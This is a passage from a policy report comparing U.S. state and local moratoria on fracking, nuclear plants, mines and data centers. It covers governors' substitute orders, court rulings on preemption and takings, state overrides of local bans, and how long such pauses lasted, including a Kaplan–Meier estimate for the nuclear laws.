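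An executive order issued in place of a bill can be stricter than the bill in some ways. Paterson's order covered fewer wells but lasted past the bill's end date, according to SEJ's *New York Governor Vetoes Fracking Bill*. Hochul's order does not exempt projects that have started construction, while the legislature's bill does, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

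Hochul's order may also last longer than the bill's one-year moratorium would have. It stays in effect until the state finishes an environmental review, so Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) warns developers that their applications are on hold for "an indefinite period." An earlier version of the bill had the same kind of condition, as JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits* shows, but legislators replaced it with the fixed year.

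The order leaves developers several ways to proceed. It covers only permits that involve official discretion, so a project that needs only a registration or coverage under an existing general permit can go ahead. Davis Polk also suggests that developers consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 megawatts, though this advice would be much less useful under the bill's 20-megawatt threshold.

New York's gas industry had complained that the 2010 bill would stop virtually all drilling in the state, and it welcomed Paterson's narrower order as middle ground, according to the news report reposted by Toxics Targeting. In New Jersey, however, Christie's moratorium angered both the gas industry and environmental groups, The Washington Times (2011) reported. No company had expressed interest in drilling there, according to *New Jersey Fracking Policy*, so the industry was probably more worried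 about the precedent than about lost wells.

In 2026 Tech:NYC, which represents companies including Google and Meta, said that 12 months was "far too long" but praised Hochul for addressing the underlying questions and promised to keep working with her. Hochul also said she would seek to repeal sales tax exemptions for data centers, Axios reported, so the companies had another reason to stay on good terms with her.

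The governors' motives are harder to compare. Hochul was running for reelection against Bruce Blakeman, who opposed a statewide pause, and voters worried about utility costs. Her office said the legislature's bill was complex and needed more work, according to Fortune (2026). An order let her act before the election without accepting the whole bill. Paterson was about to leave office, so reelection cannot explain his decision. He cited jobs, while Christie wanted to wait for two federal studies.

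Legislators can see a substitute as a way to gain time. In *Moving Forward in the Fight Against Fracking* (2010), Senator Thomas Duane, a cosponsor of New York's fracking bill, noted that Paterson's order would delay horizontal wells long enough for the legislature to write a more comprehensive law. He was right that the delay would matter, although regulators banned high-volume fracking before the legislature did.

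Of the three governors in the table who vetoed a pause, two put a narrower one in its place. The third, Maine's Governor Mills, said a moratorium was appropriate but replaced the bill with an advisory council. Three cases are too few to say how often a veto leads to a narrower pause.

### What studies of opposition movements found

Most proposed projects never face organized opposition, even when they carry clear environmental risks. The sociologist Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet studied 20 communities where companies proposed major energy projects. They selected communities where federal law required a formal environmental review, regardless of whether anyone had protested. Only one developed an opposition movement, and it was short-lived, McAdam reports in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*

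The 20 communities held 28 protests, 24 of them in one community. In almost a third of the communities, people came to see the project as a source of jobs and growth. McAdam concludes that risk alone poorly predicts protest. People first have to see a project as a threat, and then an existing group, such as a church or neighborhood network, usually has to take up the cause.

This finding weakens the case for treating a disputed project as a cause of moratoria. Eight of the 12 successes followed an accident or a disputed project, but the table includes only states where someone had already proposed a halt, so it leaves out the places where a company built a similar facility without much resistance. McAdam calls this error "selection on the dependent variable," or choosing cases by their outcome. *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, his book with Boudet, argues that the habit of studying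 successful struggles has made movements look more common and more influential than they are.

Opposition to energy projects can be rare and still stop or delay a substantial share of the projects it targets. *Movements Shaping Climate Futures* (2020), a much larger study than McAdam and Boudet's, mapped 649 cases of resistance and found that developers or governments had canceled, suspended or delayed more than a quarter of the projects. It included only projects that people had resisted, while McAdam and Boudet counted every project in their sample, so opponents' odds seem better in the larger study. The 2020 study also found as much conflict over low-carbon projects as over fossil fuel projects, which fits the moratoria on wind farms and carbon dioxide pipelines.

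In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt asked whether political institutions explain which movements succeed. He compared campaigns against nuclear power in Sweden, France, West Germany and the United States, rating each country on how easily outsiders could influence decisions and how well the government could carry them out. Honda's *Political Process Approach* (1997) summarizes the results.

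Kitschelt rated the United States as open to outsiders but weak at carrying out policy. He expected American campaigners to work through normal channels and gain access to officials, but to change little policy. He rated France as closed to outsiders and strong at carrying out policy, so he expected more confrontation there and few gains of any kind.

The American nuclear cases only partly fit his prediction. Campaigners did use ballots and legislatures, but 16 states later restricted new plants, a considerable change in policy. A theory about national institutions also can't explain why New York banned fracking while Pennsylvania allowed it. Both states have two legislative chambers and a governor with a veto. Honda notes that critics found the theory too static to explain how movements change, and better at explaining movements than policy outcomes.

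Felix Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* tested a wider range of explanations in 18 industrialized democracies, using statistics for all of them and closer study of a few. Kolb complains that earlier work rarely covered more than four countries, and usually the same four. He compared the nuclear capacity each country had planned with what it built before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. He found that public opinion, conflict among political leaders, institutions and the difficulty of the anti-nuclear movement's goal all affected the outcome.

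Kolb's results conflict with the comparison of state moratoria in two ways. First, he found that a movement's goal mattered. He had expected movements to do better when they only had to keep nuclear power out, as in Denmark and Ireland, than when they had to make a country abandon it. This finding fits the fracking record better than it fits the table, where industry size makes no difference. Second, Kolb argues that earlier researchers exaggerated the importance of institutions because they left out public opinion. The table leaves it out too, because few of the older cases have comparable polls.

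Institutions may also work differently for a moratorium than for a campaign against nuclear plants. Kolb counted features such as a second legislative chamber, strong courts and referendums as points of access for opponents. A group trying to stop a single plant can use any of them. But when a group wants a new law, the industry can use a second chamber or strong courts to block it.

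## Who can overrule a moratorium?

A moratorium can still fail after it gets past the legislature and the governor. Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, landowners can demand compensation for land they cannot use, and states can cancel their towns' moratoria. The best-known challenges to state moratoria failed, but courts and legislatures have overturned several local moratoria.

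### California's nuclear law and its stated purpose

Congress can explicitly forbid a state rule. Courts can also find a state rule preempted without an explicit ban, either because federal regulation covers the whole field or because the rule obstructs a federal goal. The nuclear industry made both arguments against California.

Pacific Gas and Electric and another utility sued in 1978 over the waste condition that California had adopted two years earlier. They won in the trial court but lost on appeal, and in 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation & Development Commission*. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock 1983) reports that the result surprised many observers because the justices deferred to the federal nuclear regulator in two other cases that term.

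The Supreme Court held that the federal government controlled the radiation safety of nuclear plants, while states decided whether they needed a plant and whether it made economic sense. A state moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would therefore be invalid, so the case depended on whether California had passed its law for safety or economic reasons.

California's main evidence was a 1976 report by the legislative committee that had proposed the law. It called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related." Without a disposal method, spent fuel would fill the storage pools, and utilities might face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down. The law also left safety to federal officials. California only had to check whether they had approved a disposal method, whereas Proposition 15 would have made the state judge whether the method was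 safe.

The utilities replied that the law would lift the moratorium once a method existed, whatever its cost. The Court answered that nobody could estimate the cost until a method existed. The utilities also pointed out that the law had grown out of Proposition 15, which was plainly about safety, but the Court declined to judge the law by an initiative that voters had rejected.

The justices accepted California's "avowed economic purpose" without trying hard to find out what its legislators really wanted. They argued that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that the state could have stopped new plants anyway by refusing each one on economic grounds. They left it to Congress to act if states misused their power.

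Congress could have ended California's nuclear moratorium with one sentence in a federal statute. In 1982 the Senate voted to declare that a new federal waste law satisfied conditions like California's, but the House removed that language.

Only two of the nine justices, Harry Blackmun and John Paul Stevens, thought that a state could also ban new plants for safety reasons.

### Virginia's uranium ban and the search for motives

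In 2019 the Court again took up the subject, in a challenge to Virginia's ban by the company that wanted to mine uranium at Coles Hill. Federal regulators control uranium milling and the storage of its waste, but not mining on private land. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared radiation from milling and waste storage, which only the federal government could regulate.

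The company lost *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to three, but the six did not agree on why. In the lead opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that this kind of preemption usually depends on "what the State did, not why it did it." He warned that searching for legislators' motives would encourage them to hide their reasons. Courts might also have to question legislators under oath, and could uphold a law in one state while striking down an identical law in another.

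Only two justices joined Gorsuch's opinion. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two others agreed that Virginia could ban mining whatever its reasons, but thought his criticism of inquiries into lawmakers' motives went much further than the case required. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, argued that a state should not be able to regulate one activity as a pretext for controlling another. SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted* concluded that how courts should treat legislative purpose remained unsettled.

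Courts may still examine a state's reasons for banning new nuclear plants. Gorsuch distinguished plant construction from mining because construction is so close to the federal government's core powers. Minnesota's ban gives no reason in its text, so a court would have to look for one elsewhere. Montana's 1978 initiative would probably be harder to defend because it required proof that reactor safety systems worked.

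A legislature is safest relying on reasons clearly within its own authority and putting them on the record before it votes. For data centers, those reasons include electricity bills, water, noise and land use. No federal agency licenses data centers as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so a state currently has much more freedom to choose its reasons than California had. Most of the 2026 bills relied on local concerns anyway.

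### When does a pause require compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A rule that severely restricts the use of land can also count as a taking, even if the owner keeps the land. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the government must generally pay when a permanent rule removes all economic use of a piece of land. The owner in that case, David Lucas, had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina before a new law stopped him from building on them.

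The U.S. Supreme Court considered a temporary version of the same problem in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Runoff from development was feeding algae in Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, and making its famously clear water cloudy. A regional agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land for 32 months, from 1981 to 1984, while it wrote a plan. About 400 people who had bought lots there, mostly to build a house, argued that the agency owed them compensation for those months.

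The landowners lost six to three. The majority held that a moratorium is not automatically a taking, because land recovers its value when the moratorium ends. Courts must instead weigh the circumstances of each case under the test from *Penn Central*, a 1978 ruling. The main factors are the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

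The majority also worried that if every moratorium required payment, officials might rush their plans or give up moratoria, and landowners would have a reason to build quickly before new rules arrived.

The ruling was less favorable to governments than the outcome suggests. The landowners had not pursued a *Penn Central* claim on appeal, so the justices did not decide whether one would have succeeded. The majority also said moratoria longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism," though it accepted 32 months because the trial court had found that the agency reasonably needed the time.

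Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued in dissent that the distinction between temporary and permanent bans made little sense. The Tahoe owners had been unable to build for almost six years, counting a later court injunction, while the "permanent" ban in the Lucas case had lasted less than two.

A one-year pause on data centers should usually pass this test. The landowner can normally still farm the land, sell it or put up a different building, so the land keeps some of its value. The family suing over New York's fracking ban may have a better argument, because the ban is permanent and mineral rights have few other uses.

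To reduce the risk further, Columbia Law School advises towns to keep a moratorium short, leave existing applications alone and allow exceptions for hardship. But of the 348 local texts that Bommarito analyzed, 77 percent contained no exemptions and 59 percent did not define what they were pausing. Only about one in five included the detailed findings that courts expect.

### When states overruled local fracking bans

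For towns, the state itself is an additional threat. Local bans on fracking led to five well-known disputes:

| Place | Local rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dryden, New York | Ban through zoning, 2011 | State's highest court upheld it, 2014 |
| Munroe Falls, Ohio | Local permits and zoning approval for wells | State supreme court struck it down, 2015 |
| Denton, Texas | Ban approved by voters, 2014 | Legislature overrode it, 2015 |
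| Longmont, Colorado | Ban approved by voters, 2012 | State supreme court struck it down, 2016 |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | Five-year moratorium approved by voters, 2013 | State supreme court struck it down, 2016 |

The New York and Ohio courts reached opposite results mainly because their states' laws differed. New York law barred towns from regulating the oil and gas industry. The court read this as barring only rules on how companies operated, so Dryden could still use zoning to decide where they operated, or to exclude them entirely. A 2004 Ohio law gave the state sole authority over both the location and operation of wells, which left Munroe Falls much less room to regulate them. Even so, the Ohio court ruled against the city by only four votes to three.

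Colorado had no statute that clearly barred local bans, but its supreme court ruled against both Longmont and Fort Collins. Inside Energy's *CO Supreme Court Strikes Down Local Fracking Bans* (2016) reported that both decisions were unanimous. Fort Collins argued for a pause to study fracking, a more modest measure than Longmont's ban, but the court held that five years without exceptions made the state's own rules "superfluous," as Mineral Law Blog's *Colorado Court Strikes Down Local Fracking Bans That Conflict with State Law* explains. A shorter pause might have had a better chance, though the court did not say how short it would need to be.

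Even a good legal case may not protect a town's ban, because the state can change the law, as happened in Denton. About 59 percent of Denton's voters approved the ban in November 2014, and the industry sued almost immediately. Before any court settled the case, the Texas legislature passed a law reserving most regulation of oil and gas to the state. Governor Abbott signed it in May 2015, and Denton repealed its ban the next month. The law still let towns make reasonable rules on matters such as noise and traffic.

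A legislature can also return power to towns. In 2019, three years after the Colorado Supreme Court's rulings, the state legislature gave local governments more control over where companies could drill.

### Which towns may pause data centers?

Thirteen states had laws expressly allowing local moratoria by April 2026, according to Bommarito. These laws often limit how long a pause can last. Minnesota's, for example, allows one year. In many other states, towns rely on the police power and may have to persuade a court that it authorizes a moratorium.

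Bommarito lists only Pennsylvania and Virginia as prohibiting local moratoria altogether. Both prohibitions came from court rulings unrelated to data centers. Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2001 that a town's power to adopt zoning rules did not include the power to suspend them. Only the state government can impose a general pause on data centers in these two states, so the statewide bills there matter more.

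West Virginia's 2025 law is the clearest example of a state protecting data centers specifically. It bars local rules that "limit, in any way" the development of what it calls high impact data center projects. New Hampshire was considering a weaker version in 2026, according to Columbia Law School.

Other states, including South Dakota, have instead passed laws protecting local control. A 2026 Florida law lets communities set stricter standards or reject projects, according to the North Dakota Legislature memo. These protections are weaker than they sound, because a later legislature can repeal them. South Dakota's law mainly protects towns from state agencies, and requires legislators to vote openly if they want to take the power back.

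State preemption can stop a town from accepting a data center as well as from refusing one. Maine's bill for a statewide moratorium, for example, would have stopped the town of Jay from approving the data center it wanted.

### Lawsuits over data center pauses

Developers have begun to sue, so far mainly over local moratoria. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) describes three cases.

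Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium. A developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The commissioners rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it. The developer dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, so no judge ruled on whether the county had acted lawfully.

In Chatham County, North Carolina, a company says it had spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county confirmed that zoning allowed it. The company argues that it has a vested right to continue, meaning the county cannot change the rules for a project after the company has relied on official approval. This claim could force the county to let the project go ahead, whereas the takings claim in the Tahoe case was about money.

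The third dispute is in Imperial County, California, where a developer wants to build the largest data center in the state. California allows an emergency moratorium only if there is a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare, and the developer argues that local opposition doesn't qualify. At a hearing on July 28, 2026, the judge pressed the county to say what irreparable harm its moratorium would prevent.

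When Thompson Hine published *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* in July, no one had sued over New York's Executive Order 62, but the law firm thought lawsuits were likely. WilmerHale's later account mentions no lawsuit. A challenger could argue that Governor Hochul had exceeded her authority or interfered with contracts and pending applications. If she signed the legislature's bill, the argument about her authority would no longer work against the parts of the pause that the bill covers.

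The order also has features that should help the state in a takings case. It spares completed applications, and it gives officials specific work to do during the pause. By February 12, 2027, the state's utility department must publish a proposal on connecting large power users, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

Developers may also see little point in suing over a short pause. The California nuclear case took five years and the Tahoe case about 18. Unless a judge suspends a one-year moratorium early on, it will probably expire before the courts decide whether it was legal.

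### Could federal AI policy override these pauses?

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have mainly concerned how companies develop and use AI, and much less where they put buildings. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials in the order to draft a federal law that would preempt many of them.

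The order said that the draft should leave state rules on data center infrastructure alone, except for general permitting reforms. A federal law could therefore still affect permits. The order cannot override a state moratorium by itself because the president would need authority from Congress.

Developers could still challenge a moratorium under existing federal law. WilmerHale expects challenges under the Federal Power Act, which gives federal regulators control over interstate electricity transmission and wholesale sales. It also mentions the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine limiting state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce. A pause that applied equally to local and out-of-state companies would be easier to defend.

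Congress could also impose its own moratorium. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt new data centers nationwide until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. A federal halt would override West Virginia's law and any other state policy that favored construction. Congress could openly give AI safety as its reason, but doing so would be risky for a state. If Congress later put a federal agency in charge of AI safety, developers could use the 1983 nuclear ruling to argue that the state's moratorium was no longer valid.

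## How long did the moratoria last, and what did they stop?

Some of the state moratoria compared here expired on a date written into the law, some became permanent bans, and legislatures repealed others, but many are still in force. No court has ended any of them. Half of the moratoria that began with a fixed end date ended within two years. Most of the nuclear laws with a known start date have lasted more than 40 years, though they probably blocked very few reactors, because utilities almost everywhere had stopped ordering them.

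### Fixed dates and open-ended conditions

The table below covers moratoria other than those on nuclear plants. It leaves out the fracking bans in Vermont, Washington and California, which were permanent from the start, and the pauses on hog farms in Mississippi and carbon dioxide pipelines in California, whose end dates are unclear.

| Moratorium | Start | Planned end | Actual end | How it ended |
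|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, uranium mines | 1982 | July 1983 | In force | Renewed, then made conditional |
| North Carolina, hog farms | March 1997 | March 1999 | 2007 | Renewed, then converted to permanent standards |
| Wisconsin, sulfide mines | 1998 | Proof that similar mines had not polluted | 2017 | Repeal |
| New York, fracking | 2008 | End of state review | 2015 | Converted to permanent ban |
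| Connecticut, wind farms | 2011 | Adoption of rules, due July 2012 | April 2014 | Condition met |
| New Jersey, fracking | January 2012 | January 2013 | January 2013 | Expiry |
| Maryland, fracking | 2015 | October 2017 | April 2017 | Converted to permanent ban |
| North Carolina, wind farms | July 2017 | December 2018 | December 2018 | Expiry |
| Oregon, fracking | 2019 | January 2025 | January 2025 | Expiry |
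| New York, crypto mines | November 2022 | November 2024 | November 2024 | Expiry |
| Illinois, carbon dioxide pipelines | July 2024 | New federal rules, or July 2026 | By July 2026 | Expiry under the 2024 law |
| New York, data centers | July 2026 | End of state review, announced as up to a year | In force | — |
| Texas, data centers | August 2026 | End of audit | In force | — |

Of these moratoria, eight began with a fixed end date, and five of those ended on schedule. Legislators continued the other three in some form. Maryland banned fracking, North Carolina kept extending its halt on hog farms, and Virginia replaced its end date with a condition.

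Supporters need a new majority to extend a moratorium that has a fixed end date, but one that lasts until a condition is met continues unless opponents win a majority to end it. New York's crypto moratorium expired on time, and the 2025 bill to revive it never got a vote. Wisconsin's mining law had no end date and lasted 19 years.

How long a conditional moratorium lasts also depends on who can meet the condition. Connecticut's wind moratorium ended after three years because a state agency could write the missing rules and a committee of legislators could approve them. No other state moratorium in this report, including the nuclear ones, ended because someone met its condition.

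### Why the nuclear waste condition lasted so long

| State | Start | Planned end | How it ended | Years in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1973 | Approved waste disposal | Repeal, April 2026 | 53 |
| Rhode Island | 1974 | None; legislature can approve a plant | In force | 52+ |
| Vermont | 1975 | None; legislature can approve a plant | In force | 51+ |
| California | 1976 | Approved reprocessing and disposal technology | In force | 50+ |
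| Hawaii | 1978 | None; legislature can approve a plant | In force | 48+ |
| Montana | 1978 | None; voters can approve a plant that meets conditions | Repeal, May 2021 | 43 |
| Oregon | 1980 | Licensed waste site, plus voters' approval | In force | 46+ |
| Massachusetts | 1982 | Working waste site, plus voters' approval | In force | 44+ |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | Waste site | Repeal, April 2016 | 33 |
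| Kentucky | 1984 | Approved waste disposal | Repeal, March 2017 | 33 |
| Illinois | 1987 | Approved disposal technology | Repeal in two steps, complete June 2026 | 39 |
| Minnesota | 1994 | None | In force | 32+ |
| West Virginia | 1996 | Waste site with 24 months of operation | Repeal, 2022 | 26 |
| Connecticut | By 2006 | Approved disposal technology | In force, partly lifted | 20+ |
| Maine | By 2006 | Working waste site, plus voters' approval | In force | 20+ |
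| New York (Long Island) | No firm date | None | In force | Unknown |

Three of the start dates come from accounts of the repeals. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* (2026) dates New Jersey's law to 1973, which would make it older than Rhode Island's. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Governor Walker signs nuclear energy bill into law* (2016) dates Wisconsin's moratorium to 1983, and Stites & Harbison's *What's New for the Environment?* (2017) dates Kentucky's to 1984.

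Eleven of the 16 laws had a condition about spent fuel. Most of these conditions required the federal government to approve a disposal technology or open a permanent site, so states and utilities could not satisfy them on their own. Congress ordered a study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, and the government chose it as the only site in 2002. Congress withdrew funding in 2011 because Nevada still opposed the site, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. Nevada's opposition helped keep reactors out of Wisconsin and Kentucky, whose laws had such conditions.

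The delay also gave the laws' defenders a better argument. In 2009 the industry sought repeals in Minnesota, Wisconsin, Illinois, West Virginia, Kentucky and Hawaii, and failed in all six, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear lobby goes 0-6 in overturning state bans*, which draws on a tally by an anti-nuclear group. Minnesota's House voted 70 to 62 to keep the ban. Frank Hornstein, who defended it, argued that reactor technology had advanced but "we haven't solved the issue of waste." In 2008, a campaign to put the repeal of California's law on the ballot collected too few signatures.

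Repeal became easier once legislators stopped insisting on permanent disposal of spent fuel. Plants had stored it on site for decades, and Kentucky and New Jersey rewrote their laws to accept storage instead. *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that California's legislators are now much less worried about spent fuel than about meeting the state's clean energy goals.

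### The nuclear repeals, 2016 to 2026

Wisconsin was the first state to repeal its law. Every earlier attempt there had failed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Wisconsin Pushes Nuclear Power Forward* (2016). Scott Walker, a Republican, had promised a repeal when he first ran for governor in 2010. Daily Energy Insider reported that the bill he signed began as a proposal from nuclear engineering students and drew support from building trades, manufacturers and some environmentalists.

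A Wisconsin Assembly committee approved the bill to lift the state's moratorium on new nuclear plants 13 to 0, and the Senate passed it 23 to 9, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 384* (2016). Supporters wanted another option for meeting federal limits on greenhouse gases. The sponsor, Kevin Petersen, said he knew of no plans to build a plant, according to WPR's *Assembly OKs Lifting Moratorium On New Nuclear Power Plants*. Opponents said the state still had no clear plan for the waste.

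Erwin (2017) reports in *'Leeper Act' Sets Stage for Kentucky to Compete in Nuclear Energy Market* that Kentucky's repeal took ten years of attempts. A 2016 bill passed the Senate but got no further than a House committee (Kentucky General Assembly, *Senate Bill 89*). Republicans then gained control of the House as well as the Senate and the governor's office, and the 2017 bill passed the House 65 to 28.

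Kentucky's campaign came mainly from the west of the state, where a uranium enrichment plant had closed in 2013 and left skilled workers without jobs in their field. Coal had long been the main obstacle, and one Republican from the coalfields still called the bill "a kick in the teeth." But by 2017 the state's mines employed just over 6,300 people, down from 31,000 in 1990, according to the Associated Press' *In Kentucky coal country, lawmakers open up to nuclear power*.

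Montana legislators removed a requirement, adopted by voters in 1978, that voters approve proposed nuclear power projects. The sponsor, Republican Derek Skees, argued that elected representatives could decide on a plant themselves. The utility NorthWestern Energy supported him, and the state Senate was considering small reactors as a replacement for the coal plant at Colstrip. Three environmental groups supported studying nuclear power but wanted voters to keep the final say, according to *House Committee Considers Removing Voter Approval Requirement For Proposed Nuclear Power Projects* (Desroches, 2021). In the House, every Republican voted for the bill and almost every Democrat voted against it, the Missoula Current reported.

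West Virginia's 1996 law set conditions about waste and cost, but it was meant to protect the coal industry, according to Tate's *Justice Signs Bill To End Nuclear Power Ban*. Coal still supplied 88 percent of the state's electricity in 2022. By then coal was in decline nationwide, and the legislature voted 76 to 16 and 24 to 7 to repeal the law, according to Government Technology's *West Virginia Bill Eases Nuclear Power Restrictions*. Supporters cited economic development and lower emissions. In all three coal states, nuclear power had begun to look more like a possible replacement for coal than a competitor to it.

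Connecticut has lifted only part of its moratorium. It exempted the Millstone nuclear site in 2022, and in 2025 it let towns agree to host advanced reactors through a local vote. *Where states stand on nuclear* (Hartman, 2026) calls the 2025 change a repeal, but Hartman's employer, the Nuclear Energy Institute, lists Connecticut as partly restricted. The institute's label seems more accurate, since a developer still needs a town's consent anywhere except Millstone. The policy also has active opponents. Protesters gathered outside a meeting of New England governors about nuclear power in September 2026 (Beyond Nuclear International, *Governors take a nuclear wrong turn*, 2026).

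Illinois needed two steps because its governor vetoed the first full repeal. In August 2023 JB Pritzker, a Democrat, rejected a bill that would have allowed reactors of any size. He acted at the request of the House speaker's leadership team and of advocates, according to his veto message (Governor of Illinois, 2023). The American Nuclear Society reported that he objected that the bill lacked safety protections and warned that large reactors would lead to "exorbitant ratepayer-funded bailouts."

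Within months, legislators replaced the vetoed bill with one that allowed only reactors of up to 300 megawatts, and Pritzker signed it in December 2023. Other governors had handled broad moratoria in much the same way, by accepting narrower versions. Facing projected power shortages, the legislature later removed the size limit in a wider energy law, by votes of 70 to 37 and 37 to 22, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Pritzker signed that law on January 8, 2026, and it took effect on June 1, according to Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026).

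New Jersey's Governor Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, signed her state's repeal on April 8, 2026, arguing that lower electricity prices required more supply. The state's Chamber of Commerce agreed and listed data infrastructure among the new sources of demand, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). In July, Sherrill signed a law to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026).

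Republican legislatures passed the first four repeals, while Democrats led the changes in Connecticut, Illinois and New Jersey. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) attributes the Democrats' change of mind to rising demand for electricity, slow growth in wind and solar power, and federal money for reactors. Data centers, which states are now trying to pause, account for much of the new demand and are therefore one reason states are dropping their oldest moratoria.

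Eight states still have statewide restrictions on new nuclear plants. California passed a bill in 2026 that only orders an assessment of new plants (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry*, 2026), and Minnesota funded a study (Construction Owners, *States Accelerate Nuclear Planning as Power Demand Reshapes Energy Strategy*, 2026). In New York, Senator Kevin Parker, who sponsored the crypto moratorium, planned to propose a new two-year moratorium on nuclear projects.

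### How long does a nuclear law usually last?

The six repealed laws lasted about 38 years on average. That understates how long such laws last, because it leaves out the ones still in force. The seven of those with known start dates have already lasted an average of 46 years. California's law has lasted 50 years so far, but its final length is unknown, which makes it a censored case.

The Kaplan–Meier method can use both kinds of case. Medical researchers often use it for trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. For each age at which a law ended, the method takes the laws that had reached that age and calculates what share of them survived. It then multiplies the shares together:

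S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of laws still in force after t years. For each age up to t at which a law was repealed, nᵢ is the number of laws that had reached that age and dᵢ is the number repealed at that age. The calculation below covers the 13 laws with known start dates. It uses the calendar year minus the start year as a law's age and treats Illinois's law as ending in 2026.

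| Age at repeal | Laws that reached this age | Repealed | Share surviving | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 years | 13 | West Virginia | 12/13 | 92% |
| 33 years | 11 | Wisconsin, Kentucky | 9/11 | 76% |
| 39 years | 9 | Illinois | 8/9 | 67% |
| 43 years | 8 | Montana | 7/8 | 59% |
| 53 years | 1 | New Jersey | 0/1 | 0% |

Minnesota's law is 32 years old, so it counts among the 13 laws at age 26 but not among the 11 at age 33. California's counts at every step through age 43. Counting this way uses what is known about each law without guessing when it will end.

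The method estimates that 59 percent of the laws last longer than 43 years. The last row means very little, because only New Jersey's law was old enough to count, and its repeal alone takes the estimate to zero. The estimated median of 53 years also depends on that one repeal.

The estimated median also depends on which laws are counted. Rhode Island, Vermont and Hawaii only require the legislature to approve a plant, so a developer there can ask for a vote without seeking a repeal. Without those three states, the estimated median falls to 43 years.

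A more serious problem is that the chance of repeal changed over time. The 13 laws had been in force for a combined 448 years before the first repeal, Wisconsin's in 2016. Legislatures have since repealed five more over a combined 102 years in force, or about 5 percent of the remaining laws each year. West Virginia's law ended after 26 years and New Jersey's after 53, but they ended only four years apart. The politics of the past decade probably mattered more than the age of each law, so the survival estimate describes these laws better than it predicts how long a new one would last.

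### Did the nuclear laws stop any reactors?

Federal regulators issued 23 construction permits for reactors in 1974, 13 in 1978 and two in 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024*. They then authorized no new reactors until 2012, even in the 34 states without restrictions, so state laws can hardly explain the halt.

California's law is the most likely exception. The state acted in 1976, while utilities there were still planning many more plants. Federal regulators issued another 30 permits nationwide between 1977 and 1979, and without the law, California might have received a few of them. But utilities also canceled many planned reactors in states that had no moratorium.

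Restrictions on new projects also did little to stop the industry's growth in the short run, because companies kept finishing plants that already had permits. The number of operable reactors in the country rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990.

Cost was an obstacle to building reactors even where they were legal. Missouri had no moratorium, but voters had barred utilities from charging customers for a plant before it was finished. In 2009 the utility Ameren failed to get that rule repealed and abandoned its plan for a reactor, Electricity Forum reports. Between 2012 and 2018 federal regulators issued 14 licenses of a new type that covers both building and running a reactor. By September 2024, only two of the licensed reactors were operating.

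Repeals have not led quickly to construction. Kentucky had no nuclear generation in April 2026, nine years after its repeal, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*. This is only weak evidence that its moratorium had no effect, since supporters of repeal always said a plant would take a decade or more. Moratoria may matter more now than for most of their history, because states such as New Jersey again want to buy nuclear power.

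### Did blocked projects move elsewhere?

Even when a moratorium stops a project, the company may build it in another state, which is known as leakage. If a state blocks 500 megawatts of data centers and companies build 400 of those megawatts elsewhere, the leakage rate is 80 percent and the national total falls by only 100 megawatts. No reliable estimate of this rate appears to exist for any of the moratoria here, because estimating it requires knowing what companies would have built without them.

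A company cannot move a mineral deposit to another state, so a state moratorium can keep the deposit in the ground. Virginia's moratorium has kept the uranium at Coles Hill unmined for more than 40 years, though buyers could get uranium from other mines. New York's gas also stayed underground, but companies kept drilling in Pennsylvania's part of the Marcellus Shale while New York was still reviewing permits.

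Most of that drilling in Pennsylvania would probably have happened without New York's restrictions, since companies had started there before New York's review began to matter and would still have wanted the gas. New Yorkers also kept burning gas. The ban protected land and water within the state, but it probably did much less to reduce national gas production.

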